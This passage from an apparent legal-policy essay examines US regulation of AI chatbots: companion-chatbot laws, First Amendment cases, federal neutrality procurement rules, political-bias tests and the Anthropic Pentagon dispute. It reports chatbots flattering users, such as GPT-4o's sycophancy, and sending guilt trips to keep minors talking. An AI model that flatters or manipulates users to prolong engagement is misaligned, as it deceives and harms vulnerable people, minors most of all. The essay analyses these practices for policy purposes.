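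California followed in October 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to maintain and publish a similar protocol. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

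| Law | Reminder that the chatbot isn't human | Crisis protocol | Clause on goals or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Every three hours | Yes | None |
| California SB 243, 2025 | Every three hours for known minors | Yes | None |
| Oregon SB 1546, 2026 | Every three hours for minors | Yes | Rewards meant to maximize a minor's time |
| Washington HB 2225, 2026 | Every three hours, or hourly for minors | Yes | Eight techniques that prolong an emotional relationship with a minor |

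An inspector can check whether a chatbot gives reminders on time and can send it test messages to check its crisis protocol. Both requirements may save lives, but a company can comply with them and still train its chatbot to keep a teenager talking between reminders.

In November 2025, before SB 243 took effect, Character Technologies made a larger change to its companion service, Character.AI, by no longer letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company was facing lawsuits from parents at the time.

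### Bans on rewards and manipulative techniques

An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals" or encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Trade groups including TechNet opposed that version, and the law that passed doesn't include the clause.

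Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, AB 1064, on the same day he signed SB 243. It would have barred companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of any of several harms, including putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. Newsom feared this would amount to a total ban, since no company could promise that a model would never flatter a child. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replied that it targeted "erotica and addictive engagement" and would have allowed educational tools.

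The Oregon Legislative Assembly enacted a narrower ban on chatbot goals in *Senate Bill 1546* (2026). The law requires reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from giving minors "rewards or affirmations with the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" they spend with it. When a minor wants to leave, the chatbot also may not send unsolicited messages of "simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment", the tactic that De Freitas's team counted.

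Washington's law bans named means. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) lists eight "manipulative engagement techniques", including:

- "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use"
- prompting the user to return for emotional support
- statements meant to discourage breaks
- promoting isolation from family or friends
- encouraging minors to keep information from parents or other trusted adults
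- asking for purchases framed as necessary to maintain the relationship

Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns that companies that already follow California's law can't assume they comply with these two.

The words "purpose" and "designed" create the same problem of proof as the "design goals" in China's draft companion rules. OpenAI was trying to make better use of feedback when it unintentionally made GPT-4o flatter people. A company in the same position could plausibly tell an Oregon court that it had no forbidden purpose.

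In any case, neither clause would have protected most of the people who used that update, because both cover only minors. Washington's clause also requires that the operator know the user is a minor or direct the product at minors. Washington's definition of a companion is broad and might include a general assistant with memory. Oregon's definition requires a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship, and it exempts software that operates solely for purposes such as productivity or education.

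*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) reports that 15 states had enacted laws on chatbots by the summer of 2026. Of the bills it lists, it marks only Washington's as addressing sycophancy. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California added more rules in September, including limits on chatbot sessions. Like the time limits Meta accepted, a session limit does not change what the product optimizes for.

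Congress has moved more slowly. The House passed the KIDS Act (unrelated to the European proposal of that name), which would require regular notices that a chatbot isn't human. Senate committees approved Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act and Senator Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act. None of the three bills was publicly known to have become law by early December 2026.

### The attorneys general's letter

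In December 2025, 42 attorneys general warned AI companies that "sycophantic and delusional" outputs might violate consumer protection and children's privacy laws, according to *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* (2026). They asked the companies to let outside auditors test models for such outputs before release and to notify users exposed to harmful ones.

The letter covered users of any age, so it was broader than the statutes, but it relied on laws that do not mention flattery. It is easy to imagine a consumer protection case against a company that advertises an assistant as honest and secretly rewards it for agreeing with users. A case would be harder to imagine if a chatbot only told someone that their business plan was brilliant, since nobody has defined how much praise is deceptive.

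An official letter can put informal pressure on companies, like the FCC's "raised eyebrow", but this one came from officials of both parties, described a recognizable harm, and left any company free to make the states prove their case in court. Florida's attorney general went to court in June 2026, suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for deceptive practices.

### How to check what an assistant optimizes for

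To enforce a ban on "optimizing for engagement", regulators would first have to examine the training rewards. An auditor could ask for every reward signal, its weight and the instructions given to human raters. This would reveal a company that rewarded long conversations, but it would not have revealed a violation by OpenAI, whose new reward signal measured users' approval, or by a company whose raters preferred flattery.

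Records of release decisions would be more revealing. OpenAI's live tests compared versions on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If a company picked the version that lengthened teenagers' sessions and recorded that as its reason, Oregon would have good evidence of purpose. Regulators can get such documents. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how their companion products make money from engagement and how they test for harm.

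Regulators could let companies monitor usage but bar them from counting longer sessions as a reason to release a version to minors. This would be better than banning monitoring entirely, which would be unworkable because a sudden fall in visits may mean the product is broken.

Behavioral tests don't require access to the company's files. A tester can describe the same quarrel from each side and see whether the assistant agrees with both people, or say goodbye many times and count how often the chatbot responds with a guilt trip. If it did so in 50 of 1,000 goodbyes, the true rate would probably be between 4% and 6.5%. The statutes don't set an acceptable rate. They require "reasonable measures", which makes each ban partly a duty to try, and a single manipulative message doesn't prove that the operator failed to do so.

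"Excessive" praise is harder to count than guilt trips. Cheng's comparison with human answers offers a possible baseline, but some of those answers came from an internet forum where strangers judge each other's behavior and may be harsher than a good friend would be. A company could also train its model on the regulator's test questions and leave its other answers as flattering as before. Short tests would miss habits that develop over months in a chatbot that remembers its user.

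Launch records and behavioral tests work best together. Tests can catch a problem the company didn't plan, such as GPT-4o's flattery, and launch records can show that a company saw the test results and released the model anyway.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

In the leading case on this question, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in Florida in 2024. He had had long conversations with one of the company's chatbots, which was modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims.

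In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. The company had compared its product to video games and other protected media, but Conway wrote that it had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", as quoted by Courthouse News. She was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage". She did allow the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center.

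So the ruling left open whether chatbots have any protection. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that the company had no automatic right to appeal at that point. The parties later settled.

Other courts have done little to clarify the matter. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, also from May 2025, a Georgia state judge rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false accusation generated by ChatGPT. The judge applied the usual constitutional limits on defamation suits, which seems to assume that the output was speech. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts this with Conway's doubts. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" for Elon Musk's company xAI. Techdirt (2026) criticized the decision for counting xAI's delay of almost three months against it. As of early December, no appeals court was publicly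 known to have ruled on whether chatbot output is protected speech.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson made the main argument for First Amendment protection of AI output in 2023. They accept that an AI program has no rights. But they argue that its makers decide how it should answer, and that its users have a right to read what it produces and use it in composing their own speech. They consider the users' rights the more important ground. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected readers in this way when it struck down a restriction on delivering foreign communist mail, although the foreign governments that sent it could claim no First Amendment rights.

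Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in 2024 that AI outputs are not protected speech. Makers build these models to produce almost any statement, including many that no one at the company has thought of or would endorse, so the output doesn't communicate the maker's ideas. The output isn't the user's message either, any more than a friend's answer belongs to the person who asked. Salib would still give some protection to reading and to tools that help people speak, but less than speech itself receives.

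The GPT-4o episode supports Salib's view of the makers' rights. OpenAI could hardly describe flattery as its message when it withdrew the model within days and called the release a mistake. A company that carefully trains an assistant to follow a written constitution has a better claim that the assistant's answers are its message, at least when they reflect that constitution.

The users' claim doesn't depend on what the company meant. An adult who asks about abortion or a war has an interest in an answer that no official has altered. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) warns that governments could use control over outputs to distort how people understand the world. This is a strong reason to protect answers about public affairs, but a much weaker objection to a rule that stops a chatbot from telling a 13-year-old that it will be lonely if she logs off.

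Thayer (2026) argues in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* that chatbots deserve weaker protection than social media because they respond to individual users and aren't public squares. A week earlier, in a case about private conversations, the Supreme Court had made that argument harder to defend.

### *Chiles v. Salazar* and advice given in words

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counselor in Colorado who uses only talk therapy. Colorado barred counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support a minor's exploration of identity or gender transition. The state argued that it was regulating treatment. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, 8–1. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that speech does not become conduct just because a state calls it a "therapeutic modality", and that Colorado had discriminated by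 viewpoint. The Court told the lower courts to apply stricter scrutiny to the law as applied to Chiles.

If a chatbot's words count as speech, Washington can't defend its list by calling the items "techniques", because an official has to read a message to know whether it contains excessive praise. Some items are also one-sided. A chatbot may encourage a minor to take a break but may not discourage the minor from taking one, and it may suggest telling a parent something but not keeping it private. If a gay teenager asked whether to come out to hostile parents, an attorney general who disliked the chatbot's advice could treat "you don't have to tell them yet" as a violation.

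Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, left room for more careful laws. She wrote that a rule based on content but neutral between viewpoints would raise "a different and more difficult question", and that courts sometimes relax their scrutiny when there is no realistic danger that officials are suppressing ideas. Unlike a ban on advice about parents, a ban on simulated loneliness at the end of a conversation fits that description well, since it favors no side in any public debate.

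Under the ruling, a notice that a chatbot isn't human should also be easy to defend, since it discloses a plain fact, but California's required warning that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors" is more open to dispute. Gorsuch distinguished malpractice suits, in which a patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. A parent who has to prove that a chatbot's design caused a child's death faces a similar burden. An Oregon plaintiff, however, can collect $1,000 for each violation after showing a much smaller injury. *Chiles* may therefore threaten some statutory claims more than it threatens suits like Garcia's.

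A rule on training would avoid much of this trouble. If a state barred companies from using the length of minors' sessions as a reward signal, the rule would apply whatever the chatbot said, and nobody would have to judge a conversation. But it would miss flattery that comes from approval ratings, unless the state restricted those too.

Companies would answer that choosing how to train a model is a form of expression. *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) reports that xAI made that argument in April 2026 against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. xAI claimed that the law forced it to change "speech-based editorial decisions" in building its model. Colorado repealed the disputed provisions in May, before the court ruled on the claim.

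## Federal demands for politically neutral AI

A government can also influence how companies train assistants by choosing which assistants it buys. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that requires agencies to buy large language models only if they were developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". This is a goal mandate, but it binds only companies that want federal business.

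### The order and its two principles

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be nonpartisan and not to slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model unless the user asks for them or can readily find them.

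That exception softens the second principle considerably, because the order lets vendors comply by disclosing a model's standing instructions, specifications or evaluations. A company with a long constitution full of contestable values might therefore comply by publishing it.

The order's definition of neutrality is one-sided, though, because it names only one side's ideology. Its account of DEI includes the concepts of "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are also subjects of academic research. A model that accurately summarized studies of hiring discrimination would satisfy the order's truth-seeking principle but might seem to an official to violate its neutrality principle. The order's best example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. That was a failure, but a rule about accuracy would have covered it.

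### What agencies have required

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, explained how vendors should show compliance in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- its acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, the system or the data, such as a model card
- guidance for users
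- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency may also ask for further information, including the model's standing instructions and the results of bias tests. The memo sets no minimum score for models. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies and exempted national security systems. It will expire after two years unless OMB extends it.

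Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that vendors evaluate themselves and receive the complaints about their own products. Agencies have to revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most of the big developers already had contracts. Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, joined a coalition that told OMB that xAI's Grok violated the order, citing its claims about "white genocide" in South Africa and outputs that appeared to question the Holocaust's death toll. As of March 2026 the government was still expanding its use of Grok. When officials don't apply a rule to a well-documented case, other vendors have little idea what it requires, and people may suspect that "neutral" means acceptable to the administration.

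The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, tried to turn the principles into contract terms. It published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March, revised it in June, and issued a final version that took effect on 19 October.

| Subject | March draft | Clause in force since October |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to keep the system neutral and free of dogmas such as DEI | No general duty |
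| Accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthful answers | "Reasonable efforts" to put accuracy and objectivity first |
| Government tests | For bias and "unsolicited ideological content", using benchmarks it need not disclose | For the same things |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's costs if the agency ends the contract for cause | Reasonable decommissioning costs | Decommissioning costs up to 25% of the affected order |

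The changes followed months of complaints from industry. One contractors' coalition wrote that companies reselling or integrating someone else's model generally cannot guarantee its neutrality (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). The final wording mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, took the changes as a sign that the requirement was technically and contractually unworkable (Will, *‘Hallelujah’*, 2026).

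Within seven months, the neutrality duty became a duty to try to be accurate, but the testing power remained. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Because nobody has defined the term, a vendor can't show that it has avoided such content, and an agency can suspend the vendor's model at any time without having to show that the vendor failed.

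### Can anyone measure neutrality?

Early studies gave models political questionnaires. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (David Rozado, 2024) gave 11 such tests to 24 conversational models, and most scored left of center. But *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models gave different answers when they could respond freely instead of choosing from a list. Since people rarely ask an assistant to fill in a questionnaire, later tests have used more natural requests.

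Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and one against it. Another AI model judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and engaged. OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025) asked about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded with different political slants. It looked for five faults in the answers, including giving one side more coverage and presenting political opinions as the model's own.

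For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions.

| Test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Equal treatment of opposing requests | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% |
| OpenAI | Five faults in single answers | About 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models; signs of bias in under 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers |
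| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Slant that Americans perceive | Nearly all models seemed left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions |

OpenAI's low figure and Anthropic's 89% for GPT-5 are compatible, because OpenAI's covers all ChatGPT traffic, most of which has nothing to do with politics, while Anthropic's test consisted entirely of political requests. If one ChatGPT answer in 50 were political, for example, 0.01% of all answers would be 0.5% of the political ones. Each company also designed its own test and had an incentive to choose one on which its model did well.

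The disagreement with the public is more fundamental. A model can help both sides equally when asked to argue for them and still lean one way when answering a plain question. An accurate answer can look slanted if the facts favor one side. Americans today also place the political center somewhere different from where Canadians do, or where Americans did 20 years ago.

Equal treatment is the easiest of these ideas to check, but it can conflict with truth-seeking. If a tester asks for one essay arguing that vaccines cause autism and another arguing that they don't, a truthful model will add warnings only to the first, and so fail the test of equal treatment. Someone has to exclude such pairs from the test, which requires deciding which disputes are still open. The Fairness Doctrine's duty to present contrasting views raised the same problem with tobacco.

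A model's score can also depend on the grader. Anthropic found that its usual AI grader and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of cases, while human raters agreed with each other on only 85%. Changing the AI grader could therefore move a model's score by as much as eight points, more than the gap between Claude's and GPT-5's scores, so a contract with a 95% pass mark would have to name the grader.

A workable contract term would be much narrower than "neutral". An agency could publish a list of topics, require that opposing requests on them get answers of similar length and quality, and name the grader and the margin of error. To keep vendors from tuning their products to the test, it could keep some questions secret but let an independent reviewer inspect them. GSA's March draft instead let the government keep all its benchmarks and methods secret. An official could have filled such a test with questions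 whose usual answers the administration disliked, and a vendor that failed would not have known why.

Still, demands for neutrality may have had some effect. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their tests for political bias within four months of the order. When Westwood and colleagues told models to be neutral, people saw less slant in the answers, so developers can at least partly control perceived slant. But both companies had worked on political bias before the order, and nobody has shown that the order changed the answers the public receives.

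### What a buyer may demand

The First Amendment gives the government much more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. An agency can require a politically neutral AI research assistant much as it can specify the content of its training manuals. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government fund family planning services on condition that the funded projects did not counsel patients about abortion.

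The government loses this freedom when it uses money to control speech outside what it is paying for. Congress once required organizations that took federal money to fight AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Court struck down that condition 6–2 because it regulated what the organizations said outside "the contours of the program itself." A government also may not end a contract to punish a contractor for its opinions. The Court held this in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a case about a Kansas trash hauler who had criticized the county commissioners.

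The government can therefore probably set conditions on the model that federal employees use, but it probably can't require a contractor to sell no "woke" model to anyone. Cases between these two are harder because a developer may train one model for all its customers. If an agency's terms required changes to that training, they would also change the answers that customers outside government get. A company can avoid this by giving agencies a version with different standing instructions. GSA's March draft fitted that approach fairly well, since its tests covered the system as configured for government users. The July order is less carefully drafted, because it concerns how vendors develop their models.

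The order acknowledges the limit by saying that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI works in the private market. At the signing, however, Trump urged all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Officials may try to persuade companies this way as long as they don't threaten them.

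### Informal threats and the Missouri inquiry

*NRA v. Vullo* is the leading case on the difference between persuasion and threats. Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. According to the National Rifle Association, she offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held that this, if true, was unconstitutional coercion. Courts consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

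Even after the decision, a speaker who was coerced may be unable to collect damages from the official responsible. When the case returned to the appeals court, the judges granted Vullo immunity in 2025 because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about six chatbots that had been asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Three had put Trump last. Bailey suggested that such answers might be deceptive under the state's consumer protection law, demanded internal records about how the companies shaped their chatbots' answers, and raised the possibility of the companies losing Section 230 protection. Microsoft received a letter even though its Copilot had reportedly declined to rank anyone.

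A ranking of presidents on antisemitism is an opinion, so it's hard to see what false claim the companies had made to consumers. The letters look coercive under the factors in *Vullo*, since they came from an official with the power to sue and mentioned legal consequences. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking a records demand by Texas's attorney general that was probably retaliation for critical reporting.

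But a company could satisfy a letter like Bailey's without going to court, by training its chatbot to refuse all questions that compare politicians. That would treat both parties equally and score well on some tests of neutrality, but users would lose answers without knowing that an official had objected to them. By contrast, viewers can notice when a broadcaster drops a program under pressure, as ABC did with Jimmy Kimmel's show.

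### State laws and "truthful outputs"

On 11 December 2025, the same day as OMB's memo, Trump signed another order, directed at state AI laws. Its stated rationale is that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, according to GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*. The order told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that require AI models "to alter their truthful outputs". It also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require such changes to outputs.

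Few people would defend a state law that compelled deception by forcing a model to state falsehoods. The order's main example was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which xAI later challenged in court. But such laws typically target systems that score job applicants or tenants, and those scores are predictions rather than statements of fact. If a company trained the system on biased hiring records, correcting for the bias might make the predictions more accurate, so calling the uncorrected scores "truthful" assumes what is in dispute.

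An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. Only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can do that. In the meantime, vendors may face contradictory demands. *GSA's New AI Clause*, an analysis of the March draft by the law firm Baker Botts, warned that officials might treat demographic bias testing, which states increasingly require, as prohibited ideological content.

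### The Anthropic designation

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes Claude, was about limits on how the model could be used, not political neutrality. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, and after Anthropic refused to relax the limits, the department designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. GSA's March draft included a similar "any lawful Government purpose" licence, which Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) connects to the dispute. The June draft pulled back from that licence, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

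In August 2026 a federal district court in California held that one of the two designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the other by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

The law in the second case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had ample support for finding such a risk. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and trains it to follow a constitution, and the restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way. The majority rejected the First Amendment claim because it believed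 the department had acted in response to Anthropic's refusal to accept an essential contract term, not the company's support for AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the petition was publicly known by early December.

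Neither ruling decided whether the government may tell a company what to train a model for. A customer that needs a tool to work in wartime has a legitimate reason to avoid one that might refuse, and it could have bought from another company. But the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would also help an agency enforce a neutrality clause. If a developer refused to change how its model discusses race or elections, the agency could call neutrality an essential term and say it was rejecting the terms of a deal, not the company's views.

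Under the court's reasoning about restrictions, an agency could find a similar risk in almost any major developer's models, since all of these developers train their models to refuse some requests. The court did, however, rely on actual refusals and a live dispute. The designation can also bar other contractors from using the product in their work for the department. A vendor negotiating over a vague term such as "ideological content" now has to consider that if it refuses, it might lose those customers as well as its own contract.

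## Whether the arguments for regulating broadcasters apply to feeds and assistants

The Supreme Court has let the government regulate broadcasters in ways it would not accept for newspapers. A legislature that wants similar power over feeds or assistants needs to show that they also differ from newspapers in a relevant way. Courts and scholars have proposed several such differences, and each would justify a different kind of rule.

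### Scarcity

In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase accepted that frequencies were scarce but argued that this didn't require the government to choose among stations by judging their programs. Land, labor and capital are scarce too, and prices allocate them.

Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2011) explain in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* that regulators and the Supreme Court had confused how the airwaves are used with who gets to use them. The law can define what a licence holder may do without interfering with other stations' signals, much as it defines the boundary of a plot of land. An auction can then decide who holds the licence. Owners were already selling stations with their licences attached, so a market for licences existed, and only the first owner paid nothing.

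Experts and officials ridiculed the proposal to auction spectrum licences, but the FCC held its first auction in July 1994. By the end of 2008 it had sold 27,484 wireless licences for $52.6 billion. Congress left radio and television out of the original auction law. Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* lists regulators' interest in influencing broadcasters as one reason auctions took so long.

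Coase's reply defeats the claim that scarcity forces officials to judge programs, but it doesn't address the worry that a few rich bidders might control what a city hears. Victor Pickard, a historian of media policy, argues in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that regulators in the 1940s feared concentrated commercial power as well as crowded airwaves. But the Supreme Court rejected that fear as a reason for a right of reply in newspapers, and in *Turner* it rejected market failure as a reason to extend *Red Lion* to cable.

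Broadcasting needed a public authority because one station's signal could ruin another's, whatever the listener wanted to hear. Attention is the obvious candidate for a scarce resource online. *Recommender Systems as Commercial Speech*, by West, Novelli and colleagues, cites a description of it as "the scarce resource over which digital platforms compete". But Instagram can't block TikTok the way one station could block another, and users allocate their own attention whenever they close an app. Novels and football matches also compete for people's attention, so if its scarcity justified regulating platforms, it would justify regulating them as well.

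Computing power is scarce in a more ordinary way than broadcast spectrum. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, but they buy their chips, as publishers buy presses. A smaller company can also build an assistant on a model that someone else has released.

The small number of dominant companies is a better reason to act, but it supports using antitrust law rather than mandating goals. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court applied antitrust law to a news agency that helped its members shut out competitors, and held that the First Amendment was no defense. Antitrust remedies give audiences more sources. A goal mandate would leave the dominant company in place and give an official a say in how it used its dominance.

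### Pooled data as a public resource

The media scholar Philip Napoli has tried to base the case for regulation on the use of public resources instead of scarcity. Broadcasters accept duties because they use the public airwaves, and cable companies because they run their wires under public streets. In *User Data as Public Resource*, Napoli (2019) argues that social media companies likewise depend on a public resource, the pooled data of their users.

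Napoli estimates in The Hill's *Who should own your digital data?* that one person's social media data may be worth about $5 a month. The data becomes really valuable only when a company combines millions of people's data and can predict what each will do, so no individual has a strong claim to that value. The public therefore has a collective claim, and companies that profit from the pooled data should accept duties in return, even some that limit their First Amendment rights. Napoli's examples include policing hate speech and disinformation. The argument could extend to assistants, since developers train them on text that millions of people wrote.

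User data differs from broadcast spectrum because the government never granted it to anyone. A broadcaster holds an exclusive right to a frequency, which the government protects by punishing anyone else who uses it. Data isn't exclusive in this way, because YouTube can learn that someone likes chess without stopping TikTok from learning it too. Nor can a legislature easily solve this by declaring private records public and then restricting companies' speech as a condition of using them. Bhagwat (2025), in *Privacy, Big Data, and Free Speech*, argues that running a large platform without user data is impossible, so a condition on using the data would amount to a condition on operating at all.

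Huq's *The Public Trust in Data* (2022) proposes a way to create the grant that Napoli's argument lacks. States and cities would hold residents' data in trust and permit uses that benefit the public. This would repair the argument's logic, but it would also give officials custody of people's data and let them deny permits to companies that displeased them. ABC's dispute with the FCC shows that an official can use such a permit to pressure a company even without revoking it.

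### Intrusion into the home

One afternoon in 1973, a New York radio station played George Carlin's monologue about words nobody could say on the air. A man who had heard it in the car with his young son complained, and the FCC ruled that it could have punished the station. The Supreme Court upheld that ruling by five votes to four in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978). Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that broadcasting was uniquely pervasive, because it reached people at home before any warning could protect them, and uniquely accessible to children, even those too young to read.

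When the Supreme Court struck down a ban on online indecency in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), it relied on findings that internet users seldom came across such material by accident, because they had to type an address or click a link. A modern feed, however, chooses the next video and may play it without a click, and a companion chatbot can send the first message. A child with a phone in bed is arguably more exposed than one listening to the radio in a car with a parent.

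So *Reno*'s factual reason for not applying *Pacifica* to the internet has weakened. But *Pacifica* was a narrow decision about particular words at a particular hour, and it allowed stations to broadcast them later at night. It supports night-time limits better than a rule about what a feed maximizes. In *United States v. Playboy* (2000), the Court struck down a restriction on sexual cable channels because households could have individual channels blocked instead. A court will likewise ask why the state must turn off autoplay or personalization for everyone if parents can do it themselves.

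The state has a stronger interest in regulating when children are involved, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check ages. That law concerned material that minors have no constitutional right to see. But most posts in a teenager's feed are lawful for minors, and the harm that worries legislators comes from how many posts there are and the order in which they appear.

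### Loyalty to the user

Since 2014 Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has proposed treating online companies as information fiduciaries, which would owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. A fiduciary is someone, such as a lawyer or a trustee, whom the law requires to act in another person's interests because that person has to trust them. People reveal a great deal to online companies and can't see what happens to that information, so they depend on these companies much as patients depend on doctors.

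In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) reply that directors of a company like Facebook already owe duties to shareholders, and what helps users often hurts shareholders. Facebook's paying customers are advertisers, so it would have little reason to put users first unless the law dismantled that business model, a step Balkin has ruled out. Khan and Pozen also fear that the proposal would distract from reforms aimed at the companies' market power.

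Andrew Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2020) argues that the information fiduciary model does not conflict with corporate law. Directors must already obey laws that cost shareholders money, and a bank that manages a client's savings owes the client loyalty even though the bank has shareholders. A company's duties to its users and its shareholders are therefore legally compatible. Its incentives still conflict, however, and a court would have to police a company that could profit from any breach the court missed.

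Another objection is much weaker for assistants than for feeds. Khan and Pozen argue that Facebook provides access to a network, whereas doctors and lawyers give individual advice and need private information to do it. People ask assistants for that kind of advice, about illnesses, debts and marriages. Subscribers are also the company's customers, at least until it starts selling advertisements or taking commissions.

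The next problem is specifying what loyalty requires. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), accept that nobody can judge such a duty until someone does this. They would forbid companies to design tools or process data in ways that conflict with users' best interests. A bill in the North Carolina General Assembly, *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), uses similar language for chatbots. It defines best interests as those "affected by the entrustment of data, labor, or attention", which identifies whose interests count but not what would serve them.

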